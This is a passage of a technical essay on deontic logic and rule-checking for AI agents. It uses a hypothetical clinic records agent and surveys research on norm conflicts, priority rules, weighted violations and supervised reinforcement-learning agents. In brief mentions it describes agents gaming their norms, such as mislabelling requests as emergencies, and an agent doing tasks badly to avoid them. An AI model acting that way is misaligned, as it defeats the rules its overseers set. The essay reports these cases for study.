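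Timmerman and Cohen therefore propose that "ought" has two senses in these cases. In the first, Gabi ought to save the three people, because that is the best thing she can do, and others may criticize her if she doesn't. In the second, she ought to take the best option she can ensure now. Suppose the three will die painlessly if she buys the console today and in agony if she buys it tomorrow. Then, in the second sense, she ought to buy it today, which minimizes her wrongdoing but doesn't excuse it.

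They offer two versions of this hybrid view. The first treats both kinds of "ought" as moral obligations and sets the higher standard by what the agent could secure if she had always met her earlier practical obligations. The second recognizes only one obligation, to do the best the agent can, and treats the practical "ought" as what she has most reason to do.

The versions differ on an "instant agent", one that comes into existence fully formed. Such an agent has no past obligations, so on the first version a bad character lowers both standards. On the second version, the agent must still do the best it can. A newly installed program is much like an instant agent, and the second version looks better for judging one, because it would be odd to hold a program to a lower standard for having been unreliable since its first day.

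### Duties that may collide

Even a perfectly reliable agent can fail to meet a duty if that duty conflicts with another. In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that such conflicts are real. Greenspan (1983) explains Marcus's view with the example of a doctor who has two patients in equal need of attention. The doctor ought to save each of them but can't save both.

Marcus disagreed with the many philosophers who had thought that a moral code must be faulty if it leads to dilemmas like this. She called a set of rules consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there. The clinic's rules are consistent in this sense, because in some possible world nobody ever asks for a file during maintenance.

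This is little help to an agent whose duties already conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence lawyer who must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The lawyer could meet both duties in a world where clients never lie, but knowing this doesn't help when a client has lied to the court.

Marcus's answer was a second-order duty, a duty about how to manage other duties. People ought to arrange their lives and institutions to minimize conflicts between duties. If a code is consistent, there are circumstances in which everyone could follow all of it, and people can try to bring those circumstances about.

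Taking on a duty that may conflict with another is not always wrong. If the second-order duty ruled out every possible conflict, nobody could promise to meet a friend for lunch, because a stranger might need rescuing on the way. It would work like the pessimistic monitor, which refuses almost every request that creates a duty. Even a duty to minimize conflicts would demand too much if nothing else counted, because the surest way to avoid conflicts is to promise nothing and care for nobody. A doctor who takes only one patient avoids Marcus's dilemma but helps fewer people.

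The second-order duty is more plausible if other reasons can outweigh it. It should be stronger when a conflict is likely or would do serious harm, and weaker when avoiding the conflict would mean giving up something important. On this reading, it is usually wrong to make a promise that is certain to conflict with an earlier one, but not to make a promise that only bad luck could prevent someone from keeping. If the records agent opens a file at 10:00, when maintenance will last until 10:05, a conflict is certain, and waiting four minutes would avoid it. The agent should therefore wait, unless the doctor needs to know an unconscious patient's allergies immediately.

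The duty also applies to institutions. The clinic's managers could schedule maintenance at night or accept a temporary record while the log is closed. Either change would prevent many conflicts that the agent can only postpone.

### Dilemmas of the agent's own making

Aquinas, and later the philosopher Alan Donagan, held that dilemmas arise only from an agent's own earlier wrongdoing. For example, someone who knowingly makes two incompatible promises will have to break one. Donagan thought this reveals no flaw in morality, because making both promises was already wrong. Timmerman and Cohen make a similar point in defence of their two-obligation view, which they say leads at most to dilemmas of this kind.

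This view applies to the clinic only if the agent did something wrong earlier. Opening the file at 10:00 can count as that wrong under Marcus's second-order duty, even though the first rule permits it, because the agent knew the schedule and could have waited. But if maintenance began without warning at 10:00:20, the agent would have made no mistake. Someone who shares Donagan's view would then have to argue that the two duties don't really conflict, perhaps because one overrides the other.

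Tracing a conflict to an earlier mistake helps determine who was at fault, but not what the agent should do next. Thomas Hill objects that morality should guide people in their current situation, however they got there. This seems right for a checker too, because it needs a way to choose among violations even when the agent caused the conflict.

### Assuming compliance or forecasting it

A possibilist designer would have the checker assume that the agent will do its later duties, as the accountability check does for everyone. This keeps responsibility clear, but the checker will approve actions even when it could predict that they will lead to violations.

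Possibilism also gives too little weight to precautions. In a case from Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Andy can spend this evening playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and after either he can give money to charity tomorrow. He will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilism still permits the video games, because playing and then giving would be as good as reading and then giving. A checker built on this principle would not favor an agent that sets itself a reminder to write the log entry over one that doesn't.

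An actualist designer would forecast whether the agent will do its later duties, so a poor record would count against the agent. This prevents more violations, but it could also reward bad work, because an agent that wanted to avoid a task could do it badly until the checker stopped assigning it. Forecasts about other people could also be unfair. If a supervisor often neglects to countersign log entries, refusing to open files would punish the doctor for the supervisor's neglect.

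Securitism suggests changing what the agent can secure before relying on a forecast of what it will do. Procrastinate can't make her future self do the review, but an engineer can often make a program carry out a later step. The clinic could combine opening a file and logging the access into a single operation that does both or neither. The agent's past failures would then be weak evidence about whether it will write the next entry. Where a duty can be built into the action like this, doing so seems clearly the best solution.

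For duties that a designer can't build in, the hybrid view seems the most useful. The checker can forecast whether the agent will do its later duty and use that to decide whether it should act now, with a threshold that depends on how much harm a missed duty would do. When the checker records failures, it should still hold the agent to the full duty. If it refuses a request because the agent is unreliable, it should say so rather than report that the rules forbid opening the file. Otherwise the clinic might change a rule instead of repairing the agent.

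## Which rule wins when a new duty conflicts with an old one?

Suppose the clinic has two more rules. The records agent must erase a patient's file when the patient asks, and it must keep every file for six years. A patient now asks it to erase a two-year-old file. The request triggers a duty to erase the file, which conflicts with the older duty to keep it. Making the agent more reliable wouldn't resolve the conflict, and delaying the erasure would work only if the patient were willing to wait four years. The checker therefore needs to determine which rule prevails.

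### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

Standard deontic logic can't represent this situation any more than it could the log entry during maintenance, because its axiom $O p \to \neg O \neg p$ rules out conflicting duties. The obvious repair is to drop the axiom, but Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, shows that this isn't enough. The logic still lets us combine duties, and still treats whatever follows from a duty as a duty. Let $e$ mean that the agent erases the file, and let $q$ be anything at all:

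1. The agent must erase the file and must not erase it: $O e$ and $O \neg e$.
2. Combining the two duties gives $O(e \land \neg e)$.
3. Anything follows from a contradiction, so $(e \land \neg e) \to q$ is a logical truth.
4. Whatever follows from a duty is also a duty, so $O q$.

The agent would therefore be obliged to email the file to a stranger.

To block this derivation, logicians have to give up one of its steps. Paraconsistent logics reject the third step, for example by allowing a sentence to be both true and false, but they also lose some ordinary inferences. Suppose Smith must either fight in a war or perform alternative service, and must not fight. It should follow that Smith must perform alternative service, but Wright notes that most of these logics can't derive this.

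Other logics restrict the second or fourth step instead. Some combine two duties only if an agent could do both, or only if doing both is permitted. Others derive further duties from a duty only if the act it requires is permitted.

The first of these restrictions is too weak on its own. If the agent must erase the file, then it must either erase the file or email it to a stranger. The agent could meet this second duty without erasing the file, so the restriction allows the logic to combine it with the duty not to erase. Together, those two duties require the agent to email the file to a stranger. This argument has the same form as the one about Smith, so a logic can't reject every argument of that form. But someone actually required Smith to fight or serve, whereas the duty to erase or email is derived from a duty that is itself in dispute. The other two restrictions block the argument because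 each requires something to be permitted that one of the conflicting duties forbids.

Wright objects that all these logics contain the damage from a conflict without resolving it. A checker that used one would report that the agent both must and must not erase the file, which is true but doesn't help the agent decide.

### Types of conflict

The legal philosopher Alf Ross distinguished three types of conflict in 1958, which Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, call direct, indirect and intersecting. The types differ in how far the two rules cover the same cases:

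| Type | Cases covered | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Both rules cover the same cases | The agent must copy every new file to the regional archive, and must not copy any new file there |
| Indirect | One rule covers only some of the other's cases | The agent must not send files outside the clinic, but must send vaccination records to the health authority |
| Intersecting | Each rule also covers cases that the other doesn't | The agent must erase a file on request, and must keep every file for six years |

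An intersecting conflict is easy to miss. The agent can erase old files on request and keep recent ones without breaking either rule, so the clinic might use both rules for years before a patient asks it to erase a recent file.

The classification depends on what we compare. Olson and colleagues compare the acts first and require only that the conditions overlap. Under their definition, the erasure conflict is direct because both rules concern erasing a file. Gueiros Dias argues in *Inconsistencies in Law* that Ross and several other leading legal philosophers failed to produce a sound classification.

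Two rules can also conflict when they concern different acts. In an example from *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (2019), one rule allows sick prisoners of war to receive treatment in their camps, while another requires treatment in civilian hospitals. In a second example, one rule forbids entering an area, while another allows helping anyone in danger there. The clinic would have this problem if its agent had to answer doctors' questions about allergies but wasn't allowed to open files. To find such conflicts, a checker needs to know which acts exclude or require one another.

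It is less clear that a duty can conflict with a permission, since an agent can meet the duty by not using the permission. Munzer's *Validity and Legal Conflicts* (1973) considers one rule that forbids doctors to treat people they find injured on the road and another that permits it. A doctor who stops to help breaks the first rule, so the rules conflict on that occasion. A doctor who drives past breaks neither, but Munzer still sees a conflict if professional ethics and public policy strongly favour helping. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) adopts the classification of the legal theorist Hamner Hill, who also thought it too narrow to ask only whether someone can comply with both norms. A checker has to address this issue because it must decide whether the agent may use the permission.

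### Three priority principles

Lawyers traditionally resolve conflicts with three principles, which *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* gives under their Latin names:

- **Lex superior:** the rule from the higher authority prevails.
- **Lex specialis:** the more specific rule prevails.
- **Lex posterior:** the later rule prevails.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a 2015 statute requires clinics to keep every patient's file for six years, and in 2024 a clinic's managers tell the agent to erase therapy notes whenever a patient asks. The statute comes from a higher authority, but the managers' rule is later and more specific. The statute wins even though two of the three principles favour erasing the notes, because a clinic can't exempt itself from a statute by writing a newer and narrower rule.

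The other two principles can conflict even when both rules come from the same authority. If the managers wrote the therapy rule in 2018 and a general six-year rule in 2024, the more specific rule requires the agent to erase the notes and the later one requires it to keep them. Under Catholic canon law, the more specific of two conflicting decrees prevails, and dates matter only if the decrees are equally specific. A clinic would have to decide for itself which principle to apply first.

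Specificity is the hardest of the three to apply. Zorzetto (2012), in *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation*, observes that jurists consider the principle's meaning plain, yet often use it to remove redundancy from the law rather than to resolve conflicts. Olson and colleagues call the principle a "red herring". Someone who must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables can obey both rules by cooking something else, although the more specific prohibition seems to override the duty.

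This is convincing when a general duty conflicts with a specific prohibition, but a general prohibition covers every way of doing the forbidden act. Olson and colleagues' calculus for interpreting one person's instructions over time therefore gives priority to the later instruction in these cases. If the clinic first required its agent to report vaccinations and later banned sending files outside, the ban would cancel the duty to report. A lawyer would probably treat the reports as an exception to the ban, so specificity still seems useful for interpreting rule books.

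A checker also needs to distinguish exceptions from fallback duties. van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, discuss three rules about a cottage:

- There should be no fence.
- If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence.
- If there is a fence, it should be white.

The last two rules both look more specific than the first, but only the cliff rule cancels it. Someone who has a white fence and no cliff nearby has still broken the first rule. Van der Torre and Tan treat a breach as a violation unless a more specific duty overrides the one breached, so that offenders have little chance to claim that their case was exceptional. Similarly, if the clinic requires its agent to notify the privacy officer after emailing a file, that doesn't permit the agent to email files.

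### Deriving a permission

Defeasible deontic logic lets a rule book's author attach priorities to particular rules. In the version by Governatori and colleagues, $\Rightarrow_O$ marks a rule that creates a duty and $\Rightarrow_P$ a rule that grants a permission. Both kinds of rule hold only if nothing defeats them. Suppose the clinic has these three:

- $r_1$: $\text{file} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{send}$. The agent must not send a patient's file outside the clinic.
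- $r_2$: $\text{emergency} \Rightarrow_P \text{send}$. In an emergency, the agent may send the file to the hospital treating the patient.
- $r_3$: $\text{objection} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{send}$. If the patient has objected to sharing the file, the agent must not send it.

The managers have ranked $r_2$ above $r_1$, but haven't ranked $r_2$ against $r_3$. A hospital now asks for a file in an emergency, and the patient has not objected. The checker derives permission to send it as follows:

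1. Find a rule that permits sending the file and whose condition is true. The emergency makes $r_2$ applicable.
2. Find the attackers, which are the applicable rules that forbid sending it. These include $r_1$ but not $r_3$, because the patient hasn't objected.
3. Check whether an applicable rule in favour of sending outranks each attacker. Here $r_2$ outranks $r_1$.
4. Conclude that the agent may send the file, because no attacker remains undefeated.

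If there are several attacking rules, a different rule can defeat each one. The time to compute all the conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rule set.

Now suppose the patient has objected. Then $r_3$ is an attacker and nothing outranks it, so the checker can't derive permission to send the file. It can't derive a prohibition either, because $r_3$ doesn't outrank $r_2$. Sending the file is therefore weakly permitted but not strongly permitted. Under "allowed unless forbidden", the agent would send the file despite the objection, while under "forbidden unless allowed" it would not. The closure rule is meant for cases that no norm covers, but here it would resolve a conflict between norms that the managers had overlooked.

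The ranking must also contain no loops. Suppose an engineer ranks the 2015 statute above the therapy rule because the statute has more authority, and the therapy rule above the statute because the therapy rule is more specific. Each rule then defeats the other, and the logic derives both a duty to erase the notes and a duty to keep them. The engineer has to decide whether authority or specificity takes precedence before entering any priorities.

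### Permissions as exceptions

In this example, $r_2$ is an exception to $r_1$ that defeats the prohibition without creating a duty to send the file. Governatori and colleagues show why this distinction matters with the example of a sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light where they would otherwise be forbidden. If an engineer wrote the exception as a duty and ranked it above the ban, every driver who reached the light would have to make a U-turn.

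The paper also discusses writing an exception as a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but can't establish a duty. A defeater has almost the same effect as a permissive rule, though in the paper's logic only a permissive rule can list several permissions in order of preference. Two permissive rules never conflict, so the agent can have explicit permission both to send a file and not to send it.

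An exception may depend on definitions as well as priorities. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The software needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, or it won't treat the permission as an exception. It also needs a definition of "safe", which might exclude moving within a metre of another object.

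Neufeld used this kind of logic to train a program to play a version of Pac-Man whose norms forbid eating ghosts, even though eating them scores points. For each action, a theorem prover tested whether the norms prohibited it in the current state, and the program received a punishment if they did. The training worked whatever the size of the punishment. But the test looks only for a prohibition, so it checks for weak permission. The same test would let the records agent send a file to the hospital despite the patient's objection.

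### Sceptical and credulous reasoning

When no priority resolves a conflict, a checker can use default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, to consider each possible resolution. Default logic applies a rule only if doing so is consistent with the conclusions reached so far, so the order can matter. If the checker applies the erasure rule first, it can't then apply the six-year rule, and vice versa. Each complete set of conclusions that can result is called an extension. In 1994, the philosopher John Horty used default logic to study conflicting duties. His later work fixes the order in which rules apply, as Olson and colleagues describe.

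Without such an order, the request to erase a two-year-old file has two extensions. One contains a duty to erase the file and the other a duty to keep it. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what every extension contains. A credulous reasoner chooses one extension and accepts everything in it. This affects which actions a checker finds to be forbidden:

| Reasoning | Is erasing the file forbidden? | Is keeping the file forbidden? |
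|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | No | No |
| Credulous, choosing erasure | No | Yes |
| Credulous, choosing retention | Yes | No |

Sceptical reasoning can make an agent act less cautiously because it is cautious about concluding that a duty exists. A sceptical checker therefore finds fewer prohibitions, and if it allows whatever isn't forbidden, it will let the agent erase the file permanently. If it requires explicit permission, the agent will keep the file, since no undisputed rule permits erasing it.

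Extensions can share conclusions. Suppose the agent must write to a patient if it has either a duty to erase their file or a duty to keep it against their wishes. Both extensions then contain a duty to write to the patient, so a sceptical reasoner accepts that duty. Governatori and colleagues' procedure doesn't, because it would first have to establish one of the two disputed duties. Wright mentions a stricter form of sceptical reasoning that compares the paths of support for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

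Wright argues that machines governed by law need credulous reasoning. In one example, a statute requires punishing anyone who intentionally kills, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. A sceptical reasoner concludes only that a minor has killed someone, not whether to punish them. Following Kant, Wright holds that the law exists to settle disputes about people's rights, and that without an authoritative ruling, enforcing the punishment and withholding it would both be wrong.

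Wright's program lists the ways of limiting the two statutes. It can limit the first and spare the minor, limit the second and punish the minor, or limit both and leave the question open. A further constraint requires a ruling, so the program must select one of the first two options. Wright also applies the method to a shooting in self-defence, where a ban on murder conflicts with a permission to use force. Because criminal law has long accepted self-defence, Wright adds it as an explicit exception to the ban, and the only remaining answer is that the shooting is permitted.

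Wright is right that somebody has to settle such conflicts, but the argument requires a decision-maker with authority, which the records agent, unlike a judge, doesn't have. If the agent arbitrarily chose the extension in which it must erase the file, nobody could reverse the erasure. Credulous reasoning seems more useful for showing the clinic's managers what each ruling would imply, so that they can choose one and record it as a priority. Until they do, the checker should report an unresolved conflict instead of "permitted", and the agent should keep the file, which leaves both rulings possible. Some conflicts can't wait for a ruling, and the agent then has to weigh the violations against each other.

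### Finding conflicts before the agent runs

The managers could make these choices in advance if they knew where their rules conflicted. Inclezan's 2023 framework looks for such problems in policies written in AOPL, the language that grades actions as strongly compliant, weakly compliant or non-compliant. It stores each rule as data, including its conditions, its conclusion and the English sentence it came from. Given an action and a state, it works out which rules apply and reports three kinds of problem to the policy's author:

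- **Inconsistency.** One strict rule permits the action and another forbids it. The report includes both sentences and the facts that made them apply.
- **Underspecification.** Either the policy has no rules about the action, or it has rules whose conditions aren't met, in which case the report lists the missing conditions.
- **Ambiguity.** Two unranked "normally" rules disagree, as in the ambulance problem. The report includes both sentences.

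Inclezan's main example is a military policy. An officer may not command a mission that they authorized, but a colonel may. The rules conflict when a colonel has authorized a mission. Gelfond and Lobo, who designed AOPL, assumed that the rule about colonels was an exception and ranked it higher. Inclezan would rather ask the policy's author, because an engineer may know less about the subject than the author and guess wrong, and because guessing becomes impractical for large policies.

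The policy also requires an officer to command a mission if a superior orders it. An officer who authorized the mission and then receives such an order has a duty to take an action that is not permitted. Inclezan ranks this kind of clash as most urgent, followed by an action that is permitted but that the agent has a duty not to take. Meyer and Inclezan's earlier *APIA* treated a policy as inconsistent if its permissions and duties clashed, whereas the 2023 framework shows the policy's author which sentences to reconsider. The framework also detects policies that oblige an agent both to take an action and to refrain from it, as the clinic's rules do with erasing the file, so that the agent cannot comply whatever it does.

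The framework examines one action in one state, and assumes that the state is fully known. It will report that the clinic's policy requires an unauthorized action when a file is open, an entry is due and the log is under maintenance. It won't report that conflict for the state just before the agent opens the file, because the agent doesn't yet have a duty to make an entry. The policy's author therefore needs to test the states that an action could lead to as well as the one in which the agent would take it.

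### What priorities cannot settle

Some conflicts involve only one rule. In Ruth Barcan Marcus's example, a doctor has the same duty to each of two patients in equal need but can save only one. Neither duty is later or more specific than the other, and both have the same authority. The records agent would face the same kind of conflict if two doctors urgently needed files and it could open only one in time. Munzer argues more generally that two valid legal rules can conflict with no way to resolve the conflict within the legal system. In van der Torre and Tan's logic, every statement still follows from an unresolvable conflict, so a checker using that logic would have to detect such conflicts first.

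People may also disagree about a ranking. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) points out that people live under many systems of norms at once, including household arrangements, traffic laws and driving etiquette. Ranking norms from different systems works only if the community can agree on how to set priorities and finds the results acceptable. The clinic can program its agent to rank the six-year rule above patients' wishes, but patients who never agreed to that may object. The checker could record who set each priority, so that patients know whose decision to challenge.

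Ranking one rule above another can't make an impossible action possible. Suppose a clinic's managers decide that the duty to log access outranks the ban on writing to the log during maintenance. The agent can then log access during maintenance if the log still accepts entries, but not if the log is offline. Ranking the ban higher would remove the duty during maintenance, but then anyone who wanted to read a patient's file without leaving a record could ask the agent for it at that time.

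## What should the agent do when every option breaks a rule?

Suppose technicians start maintenance on the clinic's audit log at 10:00:20 without warning, just after the records agent has opened a file. The agent must write an entry by 10:01, but it must not write to the log until 10:05. If the managers haven't ranked one rule above the other, the agent will break a rule whatever it does, though it has made no mistake. Some of its options are still better than others. If it misses the deadline, it can write a late entry at 10:05 or never write one, and the clinic would surely prefer the late entry.

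A duty to write a late entry is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after the agent has violated another duty. When every option breaks a rule, an agent needs such obligations to decide what to do next, but standard deontic logic handles them badly.

### Chisholm's neighbours and Forrester's murderer

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man, usually called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

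1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let $g$ mean that Jones goes and $t$ that he tells his neighbours. The most direct translation is $O g$, $O(g \to t)$, $\neg g \to O\neg t$ and $\neg g$. The first two formulas imply $O t$, and the last two imply $O \neg t$. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, so this translation makes the story a contradiction.

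Writing the two conditionals in the same form avoids the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If the second sentence becomes $g \to O t$, it is true simply because Jones doesn't go. If the third becomes $O(\neg g \to \neg t)$, it follows from $O g$. But $O(\neg g \to t)$, which requires the opposite, also follows from $O g$, so the logic no longer guides Jones if he stays at home.

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle uses only one conditional. Smith must not commit murder, but if he does, he must do it gently. Smith commits murder, so he ought to murder gently. Murdering gently entails murdering, and standard deontic logic treats whatever follows from a duty as a duty, so Smith ought to commit murder. Similarly, suppose the clinic forbids its agent to send files to outside addresses but requires it to encrypt any file it does send. An agent that has sent a file could then derive a duty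 to send it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) describes the same failure with the rule that any fence at a cottage must be white. Once a fence exists, the rule implies a duty to have one.

One treatment that works is to give each norm its own violation marker and list the markers that each outcome sets. Let $V_1$ stand for not going, $V_2$ for going without telling the neighbours, and $V_3$ for telling them and then not going:

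| Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | $V_1$ is clear, $V_2$ is set |
| No | No | $V_1$ |
| No | Yes | $V_1$ and $V_3$ |

The table contains no contradiction. While Jones can still go, his best option is to go and tell them. Once he has stayed at home, only the last two rows are available, and he does better by not telling them. In Forrester's case, a gentle murder violates one norm and a brutal murder violates two, but nothing implies that Smith ought to commit either.

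### Paying the penalty doesn't make it permitted

The clinic's audit rule has the same form as a contrary-to-duty rule, since in both an event triggers a duty. But opening a file is lawful, so an agent that opens one and logs the access has complied with every rule. An agent that emails a file to a stranger has broken a rule, even if it then notifies the privacy officer as required.

A checker can easily miss this distinction. In Irwin and colleagues' format for access-control rules, the line that attaches duties to an action also authorizes the action. An engineer who used it to require notifying the privacy officer within an hour of emailing a file to a stranger would also permit the email. The accountability check would approve the email because the agent can always send the notification. The checker therefore has to test whether an action is forbidden before it checks whether the agent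 can meet the resulting duties.

### Adding up the violations

To choose among bad options, a designer can give each norm a weight and have the agent take the option with the lowest total. Suppose the clinic's managers assign 3 to writing in the log during maintenance, 2 to missing the deadline, and 1 to failing to write a late entry at 10:05. They later decide that missed deadlines are more serious and raise that weight from 2 to 4:

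| Option | Norms broken | Total at first | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the entry at once | Maintenance ban | **3** | **3** (lowest) |
| Miss the deadline, write at 10:05 | Deadline | **2** (lowest) | **4** |
| Miss the deadline, never write | Deadline, late entry | **3** | **5** |

At first the agent should wait and write a late entry. After the change it should write the entry at once, although the rules and the facts are the same. A late entry is better than none under any positive weights, so the contrary-to-duty obligation works without special treatment. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) makes this point about contrary-to-duty obligations in general.

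None of the three options is permitted under either set of weights. The checker should report this, name the least bad option and record which norm it breaks. If it returned "permitted" instead, the managers might never learn that their rules conflict.

An agent may also be unsure which norms apply. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, from October 2026, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. The car has a duty of weight 1 to move right, but a prohibition of weight 2 forbids moving right if a cyclist is there, and the car can't tell whether one is. Staying put breaks the duty in either case, for a penalty of 1. Moving right carries no penalty if the lane is clear and a penalty of 2 if it isn't.

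The best choice given the car's beliefs can therefore differ from the best choice given the facts. Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst about anything the agent doesn't know, so the car should stay put given its beliefs, even though moving right would be better if there is no cyclist. They reject averaging over the possible situations because these may not be equally likely. But assuming the worst treats a one-in-a-million chance of a cyclist the same as a probable one. It can also lead to risky choices. If the duty to make way had a weight of 3, the car would move right even if a cyclist was almost certainly there.

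The two answers are the same if the norms refer to the agent's beliefs and those beliefs are correct. Engesser and Ciabattoni reword the prohibition so that it applies whenever the car can't rule out a cyclist, and the duty so that it applies only when the car can rule one out. Staying put then breaks no rule, so it is permitted rather than merely the least bad option. This seems a fair standard for judging the car, but it still leaves the emergency vehicle stuck behind the car.

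With norms of this kind, finding the best choice becomes a standard optimisation problem called weighted partial MaxSAT. A solution must satisfy every hard condition and may break soft ones, but the total weight of those it breaks must be as small as possible. Each decision becomes a true-or-false variable. Each norm gets another variable that is true exactly when the agent violates the norm, and a soft condition, carrying the norm's weight, that this variable be false. The translation is fast, and although the resulting problem can be hard in the worst case, good solvers exist. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or measured how well it scales.

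### Penalties over a whole plan

Tummala and Inclezan's December 2025 framework applies penalties to sequences of actions. It extends AOPL, the policy language that grades actions by compliance, by attaching penalty points to its rules. In their traffic example, speeding adds 1 to 3 points depending on how far the car exceeds the limit, rolling past a stop sign adds 2, and entering a closed road adds 3. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties.

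The agent minimises penalties first and travel time second, except in emergency mode, when it reverses that order. On one trip, the non-emergency plan took 67 units of time and incurred no penalty points, while the emergency plan took 30 units and incurred 15 points. The emergency plan included driving at 85 mph where the limit was 45. The highest speeding penalty starts at 20 mph over the limit, and the model counts all speeds above 55 mph as equally quick, so 85 mph scored the same as 65. Any agent that optimises a score will ignore harms that the score omits, which here included the added danger of driving at 85 mph rather than 65.

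Tummala and Inclezan compared their framework with the earlier one by Harders and Inclezan, whose Risky mode ignores the policy:

| Domain | Scenarios | Penalty framework | Earlier framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms with locked doors, fires and contamination | 14 | Under 0.5 seconds | 2–4 seconds |
| Traffic | 13 | 3.6–18.6 seconds | 0.6–1.8 seconds |

In six of the traffic scenarios, the Risky agent found a shorter plan than the new agent did in emergency mode. The new agent stops for pedestrians and school buses even in an emergency, but the Risky agent may not.

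A later version cut the traffic times to 2.6–6.0 seconds by ignoring rules about actions that are physically impossible at that moment. This is harmless for prohibitions, but it also removes duties the agent can't perform. If the clinic's log were offline, a planner using this shortcut would assign no penalty for failing to write an entry, so it would have no reason to delay opening the file.

### The normative supervisor

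Agents that learn by trial and error need a different arrangement, because nobody writes their plans. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a normative supervisor, a module that checks a trained agent's actions as it runs. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover works out which actions comply. The agent then chooses the compliant action it ranks highest. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the rule set it violates and offers only those that violate the least. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) develops this design further.

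The test case was Pac-Man with a ban on eating ghosts, where a player trapped between two vulnerable ghosts may have to eat one. Neufeld later used the supervisor during training as well, to punish forbidden actions. On a small board with one ghost, after 9,000 training games, 1,000 test games gave these results:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
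| Training with punishments | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary training, supervised during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Training with punishments, supervised during play | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Supervision alone prevented violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that the supervisor kept interrupting. Neufeld compares this to a car that discovers a road is private only when it gets there. Training with punishments let the agent plan around the ban, and supervision caught nearly all the remaining violations.

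The punishments handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. Suppose an agent must do $a$, and must do $b$ if it doesn't do $a$. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do $a$ forbids every other action. The agent then receives the same punishment for $b$ as for a useless action $c$, so it never learns to prefer $b$. Neufeld suggested grading the punishments by how much of the rule set an action violates.

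Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor using rules that a solver may break for a penalty. Over 1,000 games on a larger board with two ghosts, their version ate 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 for the original, and ran in 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. When the norms protected only the blue ghost, it ate fewer blue ghosts but also won fewer games (90.6% instead of 94.0%), probably because it puts avoiding the blue ghost's death ahead of winning.

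Later work returned to training. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan trained agents to minimise penalties for violations, and their case studies included contrary-to-duty obligations. The designer had to find suitable penalties by trial and error, which made it hard to enforce a ranking of norms. Their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, therefore made each norm a separate objective.

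In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) has advisors representing different stakeholders argue over whether a norm applies, and trains the agent on the result. Alcaraz also identifies "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game its norms. For example, if the clinic's agent could send files outside only in emergencies, it might learn to label ordinary requests as emergencies. A penalty for sending files without an emergency would not prevent this.

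### Rescuers with conflicting obligations

Agents may also have to choose between a norm and the task they were given. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared five types of agent in a simulated search and rescue. Each of 1,000 random maps had 400 cells, five victims and five hazard zones that the norms forbade entering. A user assigned the agent one victim. The agent could carry two people at once and had 45 units of time to reach each victim.

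In one condition, entering a hazard cell broke the norm but took no extra time:

| Agent | Rescues others on the way | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

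The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, a test much like an accountability check on its existing duty. It rescued 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, and neither agent entered a hazard zone. In the other condition, each hazard cell took six units of time to enter instead of one. The amoral agent's completion rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3%, because its shortcuts were no longer quick.

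The three hazard-avoiding agents never broke the norm, so the experiment didn't test what they would do if every option broke it. It does show that an absolute prohibition can lead to fewer rescues. When hazards took no extra time, the deontic agent failed to rescue almost one in five assigned victims, all of whom the amoral agent saved. Some of these failures may be due to the agent's design, since it replaces one step at a time without planning a new route.

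### Do weights turn prohibitions into prices?

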